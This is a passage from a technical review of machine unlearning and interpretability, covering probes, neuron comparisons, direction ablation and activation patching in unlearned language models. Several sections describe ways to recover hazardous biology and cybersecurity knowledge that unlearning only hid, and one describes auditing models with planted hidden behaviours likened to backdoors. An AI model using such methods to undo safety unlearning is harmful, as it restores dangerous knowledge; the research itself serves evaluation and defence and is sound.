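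LEACE avoids the tilted probe, but it still changes features correlated with gender. If the average value of the profession feature differs between the two genders, equalising the means must change that feature too.

### Probes on unlearned language models

Linear probes can wrongly suggest that unlearning removed knowledge from a language model. Jang and colleagues trained probes on each layer of Zephyr-7B to identify the right answers to WMDP's biology questions, and after RMU the probes found nothing meaningful. Yet Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's accuracy with ten harmless samples. The probes may have been right about the activations, which RMU scrambles on such questions, but the knowledge was still in the weights. A probe's result can also depend on the prompt. In the ELM model, the filler text that brought back correct answers also made the knowledge readable by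 a probe.

False fails are also likely. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained linear probes to tell whether a text belonged to the forget set, and the probes still succeeded after all the major unlearning methods they tried. But TOFU's forget-set questions name different people from the other questions, so a probe might succeed even on a model that never saw the forget set, because that model can still tell the names apart.

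A probe can also distinguish kinds of prompt without detecting a behaviour. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), probes could still distinguish two prompt conditions after unlearning, with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy, but a probe trained to predict when the original model would give in was barely better than chance. The paper therefore leaves open whether any internal precursor of the behaviour survived.

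Stronger probes can find information that linear probes miss. In *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained probes that write out whole answers. Each probe is a copy of the step that produces token probabilities, retrained to work from an earlier layer. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a certain party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the probe at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005. On WMDP, RMU had appeared effective under linear probes, but these probes found substantial leakage.

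They also prove that hidden information need not affect the output. If moving the activation in some direction adds the same amount to every token's score, the output probabilities do not change, however much information that direction carries.

These probes' size is a weakness as well as a strength. Each has more than 100 million parameters and is trained on 80 per cent of the forget set, then tested on the rest. Some TOFU authors may appear in both parts, as with Feng and colleagues' questions. The main results don't include a model that was never trained on the forget set, so they don't show how much of the recovered knowledge came from the probes.

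Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained a model to defeat such probes. On TOFU, this lowered the ordinary leakage score to 13.0, compared with 18.6 for NPO. After brief retraining, both models scored 20.4. Once a model has been trained against a probe, that probe is no longer an independent test of whether the information is gone.

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) tests for knowledge without training a probe. It subtracts the activation for an anonymised question from the activation for the same question with the name included. The researchers expect these differences to point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and to scatter if it does not. The measure separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models tested. However, the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions must cover at least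 five authors, so some of the scatter may come from the variety of subjects. After unlearning, the measure correlated only moderately (about 0.5 in absolute value) with how well examples in the prompt recovered the knowledge.

### Six unlearned versions of Llama 3

A tester can ablate a direction in the unlearned model, instead of reading it with a classifier, and see whether the knowledge returns. In six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made to forget WMDP biology by a different method, the result depends heavily on which direction the tester chooses.

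The direction that controls refusals could be hiding the knowledge. Only one of the six models, a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU, allowed a clean test. Ablating the direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 per cent to zero but restored none of its biology knowledge, and the data rule out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. In that model, at least, ordinary refusal was not hiding the knowledge.

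Another candidate direction is the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set prompts. Ablating it raised accuracy in four of the models. The original model scored 73.2 per cent.

| Method | Before ablation | After ablation | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
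| IDK-AP (trained to say "I don't know") | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |

Ablating random directions had no such effect, and a single average direction is very unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of questions. Most of the recovered accuracy must therefore come from the unlearned models. But the test misses a great deal. Fine-tuning the RMU model on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology, raised its accuracy to 69.5 per cent.

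The written answers are less impressive than the scores. The NPO model produced incoherent text whatever the prompt. When ablation corrected a wrong answer, the model's explanation supported the new answer in only 40 per cent of the sampled cases for RMU and 47 per cent for ILU-RMU. The figures were 63 and 60 per cent for questions these models answered correctly both before and after ablation, so part of the problem is general damage from unlearning.

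## What does unlearning change inside a model, and can it be undone?

Unlearning normally starts from the original model's weights and changes some of them, so each part of the unlearned model corresponds to a part of the original. A researcher who has both models can compare them part by part, and can also restore individual parts to their original weights to see whether the lost answers return.

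Some unlearning methods are trivial to reverse because they don't change the model's weights. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model as f = (h, π, g), where h prepares the input, π is the transformer and g chooses tokens using the transformer's output probabilities. Adding an instruction to the prompt changes only h, and altering how tokens are chosen changes only g. An auditor with full access can recover the information immediately by deleting the instruction or restoring ordinary decoding. The paper concludes that neither approach satisfies the right to erasure in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

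### Comparing neurons

Each neuron in an MLP block adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its vector, then

MLP output = Σ aᵢ wᵢ.

A neuron can therefore raise one word's score and lower another's. Suppose the original model, when asked where Ilse Varrand was born, scores "Kotka" 3 points above "Helsinki". That lead already includes the effect of a neuron that is active on every text and shifts the scores by 0.2 points towards "Helsinki". If unlearning makes this neuron 20 times as active, the shift grows to 4 points and "Kotka" falls 0.8 points behind. The neurons that raise the score of "Kotka" have not changed. The strengthened neuron masks the knowledge, and dividing its activation by 20 restores the original answer.

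To find such changes, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. This works only if neurons keep their roles during fine-tuning, and Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning does reuse the functions neurons acquired in the original training. The comparison would not work with a reference model trained from scratch, because each neuron's role depends partly on chance.

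Many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" both times. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

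The interpretability company Goodfire reached a similar view with a different model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time Qwen3.6-35B-A3B processed a text, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied. Using only the description, a judge model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with random text as the comparison.

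Shone and Dunlap translate a neuron's vector into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) proposes the same tool for auditing unlearned models and explains why an older one, the logit lens, may fail on them. The logit lens applies the model's final step directly to a middle layer, as if all layers represented things in the same way. Unlearning can upset that assumption without removing the fact. The Jacobian lens first converts the activation into the form that a later layer uses:

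z = U J h.

Here h is the activation, U turns a late activation into a score for every word, and J measures how small changes in h affect the later layer, averaged over a large body of text. If "Kotka" ranks near the top of z in the middle layers but low in the model's output, something between those layers and the output is suppressing it. Unlike the large probes of Reisizadeh and colleagues, the lens needs no training on the forgotten answers, so it can't learn them from that training.

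Shone and Dunlap also tested how well neuron readings reveal known changes. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, they had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 58 models with hidden behaviours, three times each. From outputs alone, it identified the behaviour in 40 per cent of audits. This rose to 61 per cent when it could also push each model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and neuron readings raised it to 75 per cent. One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only in 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. The method can find changes that questioning misses, although it still failed in a quarter of the audits.

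### Cybersecurity knowledge in 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to public models that other developers had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The detailed figures below come from 新智元's report.

Some of the 23 models scored close to 25 per cent when they had to choose a letter, but 14 still ranked the correct written answer first on most of the questions they used to get right.

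A model could still answer most of the questions it got right before unlearning even if it had lost all of the relevant knowledge. Zephyr-7B scored 44 per cent on these questions before unlearning. If it guessed whenever it did not know, with a one-in-four chance of being right, it knew about 25 per cent of the answers and guessed another 19 per cent correctly. If unlearning erased all of that knowledge but left the model's guessing habits unchanged, the model would repeat its lucky guesses and correctly guess about a quarter of the answers it used to know. It would then still be right on 57 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly before.

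This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and real guessing habits are less stable, but they do matter on this benchmark. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, looked at the cybersecurity questions on which retraining had raised a model's accuracy and found that the right answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent of the other questions. The count of 14 models is therefore suggestive, and the better evidence comes from changing the models' internals.

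### Scrambling and suppression

新智元 describes two ways the unlearned models hide their answers. In the first, reading cybersecurity text disrupts the model's internal computation, but the model works as before on other subjects. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour that training has tied to a particular kind of input. The methods that look most successful on the ordinary multiple-choice test work this way.

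A trigger of this kind could explain why including a virus's name among the answer options made an RMU model fail unrelated questions in Thaker and colleagues' test. If so, a low score on hazardous questions partly measures how reliably the trigger fires.

The second mechanism works near the output. The right answer seems to form in the middle of the model, and later neurons suppress it. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR all work this way. They strengthen neurons that were already active on every kind of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50, and up to several hundred for TAR. This is the masking from the Kotka example on a larger scale.

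It also matches Reisizadeh and colleagues' finding that a probe at layer 28 of an NPO model gave the correct year while the model itself gave a wrong one. If TAR also strengthens these neurons on ordinary text, that might partly explain why its models could barely hold a conversation in Che and colleagues' tests.

Shone and Dunlap then tried to undo the hiding. In models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations as a whole in one direction. When the researchers removed only that direction, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

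These percentages presumably cover only the questions that the original model answered correctly, since few models of this size would get 84 per cent of the whole benchmark right. If so, guessing habits cannot explain the result. Even if a model without the knowledge could score 57 per cent, as the pessimistic assumptions above allow, scores of 72 to 84 per cent would mean that roughly a third to two thirds of the original knowledge was available again.

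As with the Llama 3 models that had unlearned biology, the answers are very unlikely to have come from a single direction shared by all the questions.

The K-FADE and CUT models also show that the count of 14 can miss hidden knowledge. Before the direction was removed, they ranked the right answer first on fewer than half of the questions, so they would have been counted among the nine models that seemed to have forgotten more thoroughly.

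### How much could a few dozen neurons carry back?

In several of the unlearned models, the researchers restored a few dozen neurons to their pre-unlearning state, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Those neurons were roughly one in ten thousand of the about 460,000 in each model, so the rest of the model seems to have kept the knowledge all along.

But the reset uses values from the original model, which had the knowledge. As with retraining, the test could be supplying some of what it recovers:

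knowledge recovered ≤ knowledge left in the unlearned model + knowledge supplied by the reset.

A small reversal is strong evidence of hiding when the last term is much smaller than the first. The size of the last term depends on what "returning a neuron to its earlier state" involves, which could be any of several things.

The researchers might only turn a neuron's strength back down. For 40 neurons that takes 40 numbers, or 640 bits at the usual 16 bits each, while the answers to all 1,987 cybersecurity questions take up 3,974 bits. The 40 numbers are also the same for every question. If a neuron is active on every text, the fact that it is active doesn't distinguish one question from another, so turning it down is very unlikely to put hundreds of separate answers into the model. If many answers return, they were probably in the model already.

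Restoring the neurons' weights supplies far more information. In Llama-3.1-8B each neuron has 12,288 weights, so 40 neurons have about 490,000 weights, or 7.9 million bits. The bit count therefore doesn't rule out that the restored weights contained the answers. A better argument against this is that the model does not store facts so compactly. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove the fact. If each fact depends on that many neurons, a few dozen neurons are unlikely to contain hundreds of facts.

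This argument also has a gap, because the researchers counted an answer as recovered when it ranked first again. If unlearning has weakened 200 neurons that favour an answer and left it ranked just behind another, restoring 20 of them may be enough to return it to first place. The recovery would then depend partly on restored knowledge and partly on knowledge that had survived unlearning.

The weakest version of the test copies the neurons' activations from the original model separately for each question, and those activations can contain the answer. For example, if a researcher takes the "John" neuron's activation while the original model processes text about a password cracker and puts it into another model, it pushes the second model towards "John" whether or not that model has learned about John the Ripper.

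Two controls would distinguish these cases. Researchers could make the same reset in a model that had the same original training but never learned the subject, and see how many answers appear. They could also replace the original values with each neuron's average over ordinary text, which would remove abnormal activity without adding any information about the question. The number of restored answers also matters, because ten could come from the neurons themselves, but several hundred would be hard to explain that way. 新智元 reports only that some answers returned, so the neuron resets are weaker evidence than the removal of a single direction.

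### Opposite results from letters and written answers

Shone and Dunlap's models scored low when choosing answers by letter, but often still ranked the correct written answer first. Feng and colleagues found the reverse in models that had unlearned biology. After retraining or with an optimised prefix, those models' scores recovered for choosing by letter but stayed near chance for written answers.

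Shone and Dunlap tested the unlearned models as they were, while Feng and colleagues tested them after an attack. Unlearning may disrupt the step of matching an answer to its letter, especially if four options full of cybersecurity terms set off the trigger. An attack fitted on lettered questions may then repair mainly that step. This would fit both results, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

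The two studies also calculate their percentages from different totals. Feng and colleagues' 26.3 per cent is a share of all questions, whereas Shone and Dunlap counted only questions that the model originally answered correctly. If the original model had scored 45 per cent on written answers, a later score of 26.3 per cent could include more than half of the questions it originally got right. A tester needs low scores in both formats to claim that knowledge is gone.

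### Reversing LUNAR's redirection

The unlearning method LUNAR is designed, almost explicitly, to hide knowledge. It retrains a single matrix in one MLP block so that activations on forget-set questions move into the region where the model answers "I don't know". It scores well on TOFU and WMDP and keeps the model fluent. The LUNAR paper reports that the method resisted several attacks on the model's internals, including rounding the weights.

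A later experiment on Llama-2-7B reversed it in more than one way. The model had learned and then unlearned a set of invented legal contracts from a benchmark called PISTOL. Comparing the weights before and after showed that nearly all of the change had the form

W after = W before + u vᵀ,

where u and v are vectors. For any input x, the output of the matrix changes by (v · x)u. The size of the change depends on the input, but its direction is always u. When the experimenter removed that direction from the activations, the model answered every forget-set question correctly at the first attempt. The facts must therefore have remained in the other weights.

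The experimenter also located the altered layer and estimated the direction without the original model, by comparing the average activations on refused questions with those on answered ones. The estimate was almost parallel to the true direction (a cosine similarity of 0.988, where 1 means identical directions). Removing it at half strength brought back 45 per cent of the answers, while other strengths tended to produce garbled or wrong text. An attacker could therefore recover a good part of the knowledge without a copy of the original weights.

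In a third experiment, the experimenter left the redirection in place and trained the model by trial and error. The model produced several answers to each question, and training reinforced those that overlapped enough with the correct text. First-try accuracy rose from 5 to 60 per cent. Most of the weight changes were in earlier layers, so the model had apparently learned to bypass the altered matrix.

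This last result is less conclusive about what survived unlearning, because the reward depends on the correct answers and so gives the model some information about them each time. But training can reinforce a nearly correct answer only after the model produces one, and for about 30 per cent of the questions it already did so at least once in 16 attempts. Giving the same training to a model that never saw the contracts would show how much of the rise comes from the reward. All three results concern invented facts and a version of LUNAR that alters a single layer. Spreading the redirection over several layers might make it harder to undo.

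### Trying to leave less to reverse

Sondej and Yang explain the reversibility of unlearning much as Xiao and colleagues do. They argue that unlearning damages features that many facts share. One way to make a model less likely to say "The capital of France is Paris" is to damage its concept of a capital. By comparing the weight changes for different facts, they estimate that unlearning this sentence weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as strongly as it weakens the sentence itself. An attacker who then retrains the model on other capitals repairs the shared concept, which also restores the fact about Paris.

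The reason lies in how training changes a weight matrix. For one token, the change is proportional to

g aᵀ,

where a is the activation entering the matrix and g is the gradient, which indicates how its output should change. When another text produces the activation x, the change alters its output by an amount proportional to (a · x)g. If a consists mostly of features that are common to many texts, a · x is large for many of them, and the change affects them all.

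Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), Sondej and Yang's method, removes the common features from a and g before changing any weights. It subtracts the part that lies along the average activation and then the parts along the directions in which activations vary most:

a pure = a′ − Σ (a′ · pᵢ) pᵢ.

Here a′ is the activation without its average component, and the pᵢ are the main directions of variation (24 for activations and 36 for gradients). What remains is more specific to the fact.

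The result also depended on what the model was made to unlearn. When unlearning only lowered the score of the correct word, the model stopped recalling the answer but still recognised it in a multiple-choice question. It worked better to change the outputs of MLP blocks in layers 6 to 12 until they no longer pointed in their original direction.

Sondej and Yang used CIR to make Llama-3.1-8B forget selected WMDP facts, then retrained the model for 100 passes on 80 per cent of those facts and tested it on the rest. They stopped CIR once the model's loss on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent. Under the same limit, gradient difference and circuit breaking lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point even before retraining, so Sondej and Yang allowed these two methods a rise of 3 per cent.

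After retraining, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the better of the two other methods on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are large mainly because the other methods barely lowered accuracy. A fall from 100 per cent to the guessing level of 25 per cent would be only 75 points, so the better of the other methods must have lowered biology accuracy by less than one point.

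Absolute scores are more informative. A simpler version of CIR, with no training on the retain set, left the model scoring 51 per cent on biology and 41 per cent on cybersecurity after retraining. Both scores are well above guessing, though the full version did better. Sondej and Yang suspect that some of the remaining accuracy comes from questions that are easy to guess. The tests were also small, with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions reserved for the results. If the final scores come from a fifth of these, they rest on about 22 and 33 questions. A score of 51 per cent on 22 questions has a margin of error of about 20 points.

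Sondej and Yang found that unlearning changes made before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 per cent usually survived retraining, while later changes were usually reversible. Deeb and Roger had allowed much more damage, up to 5 per cent on the retain set, which could help explain why so much knowledge returned in their experiment. Measuring these side effects takes little compute, so testers could use them as an early warning that an unlearning method may be easy to reverse.

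Low side effects and resistance to retraining do not prove that CIR removed the facts, because it could have masked each one separately. Deeb and Roger warned that their test might miss this case. One could look for such masks by comparing neurons before and after CIR, but this would be harder than with LUNAR or K-FADE, where a single direction accounted for much of the change.

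## Does switching off a component remove its function?

Researchers often ablate, or switch off, part of a model to learn what that part does. If the model's answer changes, that suggests the part helped to produce it, and if the answer stays the same, that suggests the part played no role. Both conclusions can be wrong, because the answer may have changed due to unrelated damage from the ablation, or stayed the same because later layers made up for the loss.

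### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

An ablation has to put something in place of the component's output, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score of "Kotka" when the model reads "Ilse Varrand was born in". The head favours Finnish towns in general, so over many questions about Finnish authors it adds 1 point to "Kotka" on average. On a question about an author from Turku, it lowers "Kotka" by 1 point. If later layers do not respond, the three common kinds of ablation give three different results:

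| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | Change in the score of "Kotka" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | −3 | Does the model need anything the head adds? |
| Mean | Its average over questions about Finnish authors | −2 | Does the model need the part that differs from question to question? |
| Resampling | Its output on the Turku question | −4 | Does it matter which question the head's output came from? |

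None of these numbers is the head's true importance. The result of mean ablation depends on which texts are averaged. If the researcher averaged over all kinds of text, the head's preference for Finnish towns would probably disappear too, and the fall would be closer to 3 points. Resampling adds content from the replacement text. One of the 4 points comes from the Turku question's effect on "Kotka", so the result from a single replacement text can be misleading.

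### Damage from unnatural activations

An ablation can also break behaviour that is not part of the component's function. Suppose a head adds about 10 to one coordinate of the residual stream on every text, and a neuron in a later layer fires only when that coordinate is below 5, so it normally never fires. Zeroing the head makes the neuron fire on every text. This may make the model answer incorrectly about Varrand and many other subjects, although the head carries no information about birthplaces. Mean ablation would have left the 10 in place and shown no effect.

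The mean can be unnatural too. If a head's output is always either +1 or −1, its average may be close to 0, a value that later layers never normally receive. Resampling uses a value that the head does produce, but the rest of the stream still comes from the original text, so the combination may be new. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that an ablation can create activations that no input could produce. Training did not prepare the model for these, so its response may be poor evidence of how it normally works. The disruption can be large, as when Elazar and colleagues ruined many of BERT's word predictions by deleting random directions.

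Rushing and Nanda measured a side effect of removing an attention head's output. Before a model turns the residual stream into token scores, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a number S that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so S falls and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the scores. They tested one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. S fell on 91 per cent of these tokens with resampling, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been adding to it.

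### The Hydra effect

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the score of the token that it ranked first. For each layer they measured two things:

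- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that token's score, with everything else in the model held fixed.
- The total effect is how much the score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond. They used replacements from 15 other prompts, because the results varied a great deal from one replacement to another.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of their input. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 add much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the leading token, and lower it less when an attention block that supports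 the token is ablated.

In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Ablating a layer that contributes 10 points would therefore lower the score by only about 3. The paper also reports that, at layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variation in the later layers' response. This figure measures how closely the response tracked the direct effect, not how much of the score it restored.

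This model has backups even though its developers did not use dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. The earlier explanation that models learn to have backups because of dropout therefore cannot fully account for them.

Whether ablation understates a layer's role depends on how the score recovers. If layer 20 takes over work that layer 18 normally does, the small drop hides a real contribution. But if a head adds 1 point and a later neuron always reacts by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes that reaction, so the score falls by 0.3. This is a fair measure of what the head adds to the final answer, and the direct effect of 1 point overstates it. At layer 23, almost all of the response to ablation came from MLP blocks that had been lowering the score, so the ablation result there may be more accurate than the direct effect.

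### Self-repair in single heads

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads in several families of models while the models read ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

For example, if switching off a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, including heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention or MLP block after them that could compensate for their removal.

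LayerNorm explains how this can happen. If S is the scaling number before the ablation and S′ the number after it, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original score is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect, without any other component compensating. By a rough measure, LayerNorm offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

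Some of the remaining compensation comes from neurons that had been cancelling the head's contribution. In Llama-7B, the top compensating neuron among the 11,008 in the final MLP block often made up for a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. The neurons that compensate most vary from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. A researcher who also switches off the backup neurons found on one prompt may therefore find that different ones compensate on the next.

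Self-repair also varies too much to be accounted for with a fixed correction. For a single head, it could be near zero on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda speculate that many layers work by reducing whatever error remains in the model's current prediction, so a later head can correct the error that an ablated head leaves behind. Some heads do not fit this explanation. Heads that look back at the previous token, for instance, do not seem to benefit from self-repair.

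These results matter less when the goal is to find the main components behind a behaviour. A few components usually matter far more than the others, so they tend to stand out even if ablation understates the importance of every component. Components of middling importance are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

### Facts that depend on many neurons

A fact can also survive an ablation because the model already had several ways to recall it. Shone and Dunlap studied how models recall facts by switching off neurons and moving their outputs to other layers. They found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. The neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls it along several paths. For Varrand's birthplace, one path might run through neurons that add "Finland" and another through neurons that add "port".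 Switching off a single neuron and still getting "Kotka" is therefore weak evidence that the neuron plays no part.

They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. This could make backups common, since a neuron in a later layer can add much the same concept as one in an earlier layer.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons, a small share of the whole model, are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. For questions that go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the separate steps, and steering them changed the answer. But a group that is enough to control a behaviour may not be the only one that can produce it, so ablating it might not remove the behaviour. Ablating a larger group makes it harder for the model to compensate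 but also increases the risk of general damage.

### Patching a pathway that is normally dormant

The opposite error is to find a function where there is none. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can happen with activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on another text. Resampling ablation is one use of it. Researchers can also patch only one direction v and leave the rest of the activation alone. If b is the current activation and a is the activation on the other text, the result is

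b patched = b + (v · a − v · b) v,

where v has length 1.

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. Coordinate 1 equals 1 when the text has a certain feature and −1 when it doesn't, but no later part of the model uses it. Coordinate 2 is the output and is 0 on every real text. The current activation is (1, 0), and a researcher patches in values from a text with activation (−1, 0).

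| What the researcher patches | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate 2 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal direction is v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The two activations differ by −√2 along it, so the patch adds −√2 × v = (−1, −1) to (1, 0), giving (0, −1), an activation that no real text produces. The two activations differ only in coordinate 1, but the patch adds half of that difference to each coordinate. The output changes as if the diagonal carried the feature, although the model never uses the feature.

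A direction like this is easy to find by accident, because researchers often search by computer for directions that change the output as intended. Makelov and colleagues ran such a search on GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences. In one example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first, both in the neurons of one MLP block that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task and in the residual stream after the same layer.

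The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. At 100 per cent the preference is gone, and above that it has reversed.

| What the researchers patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

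The disconnected part of a direction cannot affect what comes next. It can be identified exactly in the MLP block, which turns 3,072 neuron activations into an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues approximated it using the three attention heads that mainly copy the name. In the MLP block, most of the effect vanished without the disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. After the researchers replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers, the search found a direction there with a stronger effect, so the search's success is poor evidence of anything the block had learned.

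The same problem affects claims about where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, the search found directions that changed the answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome, but patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. Makelov and colleagues then studied ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix. Others had noticed that ROME can work even in layers that do not seem to contain the fact. In layers 20 to 35, patches along a single direction closely imitated ROME's edits, but lost nearly all their effect without the disconnected part. A successful edit to a layer therefore does not prove that the layer stored the old fact.

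### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that such directions are facts about how the network represents information, and that the test for illusions can reject a good direction.

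Wu and colleagues' counterexample is a tiny network from the original paper. For an input x, it computes three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is x. Both sides agree that the third value carries the signal. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues then split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone raises the output by only 0.8, to 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the original effect.

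However, the 20 per cent depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it restores the full effect. The misleading diagonal also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction can affect the network's single output. This toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones.

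Their criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The direction in the MLP block made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also object to measuring the fall in preference as a percentage, because if a model favours one name by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, a shift to 50.25 counts as a fall of about half. The objection is fair, but GPT-2's average preference was about 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7 per cent leaves it at roughly 6 to 1. This is a substantial effect for one component, even if the model still gives the right name.

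In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model return the other prompt's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. The experiments on names avoid this problem because their tests used new names, objects and sentence patterns.

A deeper disagreement is about what counts as a pathway. In the two-coordinate example, patching along the other diagonal gives (0, 1), the opposite effect, so one could say that the model has two real pathways that always cancel out. Makelov and colleagues concede that this is possible in the MLP block but think it unlikely, partly because the search also works with random weights. A patch along a dormant direction can verify the claim that a researcher can control the output from that point, but not the claim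 that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

### Controls for an ablation claim

Suppose a researcher claims that one attention head carries Varrand's birthplace to the end of the sentence. The researcher should start by resampling the head's output from many questions about other authors, rather than rely on zero ablation alone. Resampling keeps the output close to normal and changes mainly the birthplace. Mean ablation should support the same conclusion. If the head is supposed to carry only this fact, the researcher should also check that the model can still answer questions about Varrand's books and other authors' birthplaces. If those answers fail too, the ablation may have caused general damage.

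The researcher can then measure how far the ablation pushes the model outside its normal range, for instance by comparing the residual stream's length and the values of S with those on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing S at its original value during the ablation, which prevents LayerNorm from compensating. They also recommend path patching, which changes what the head sends along one route and leaves its other routes alone. Comparing the direct and total effects shows whether later layers have responded. If they have, a small drop in the score is no reason to reject the claim, and the researcher should ablate the head together with its likely backups.

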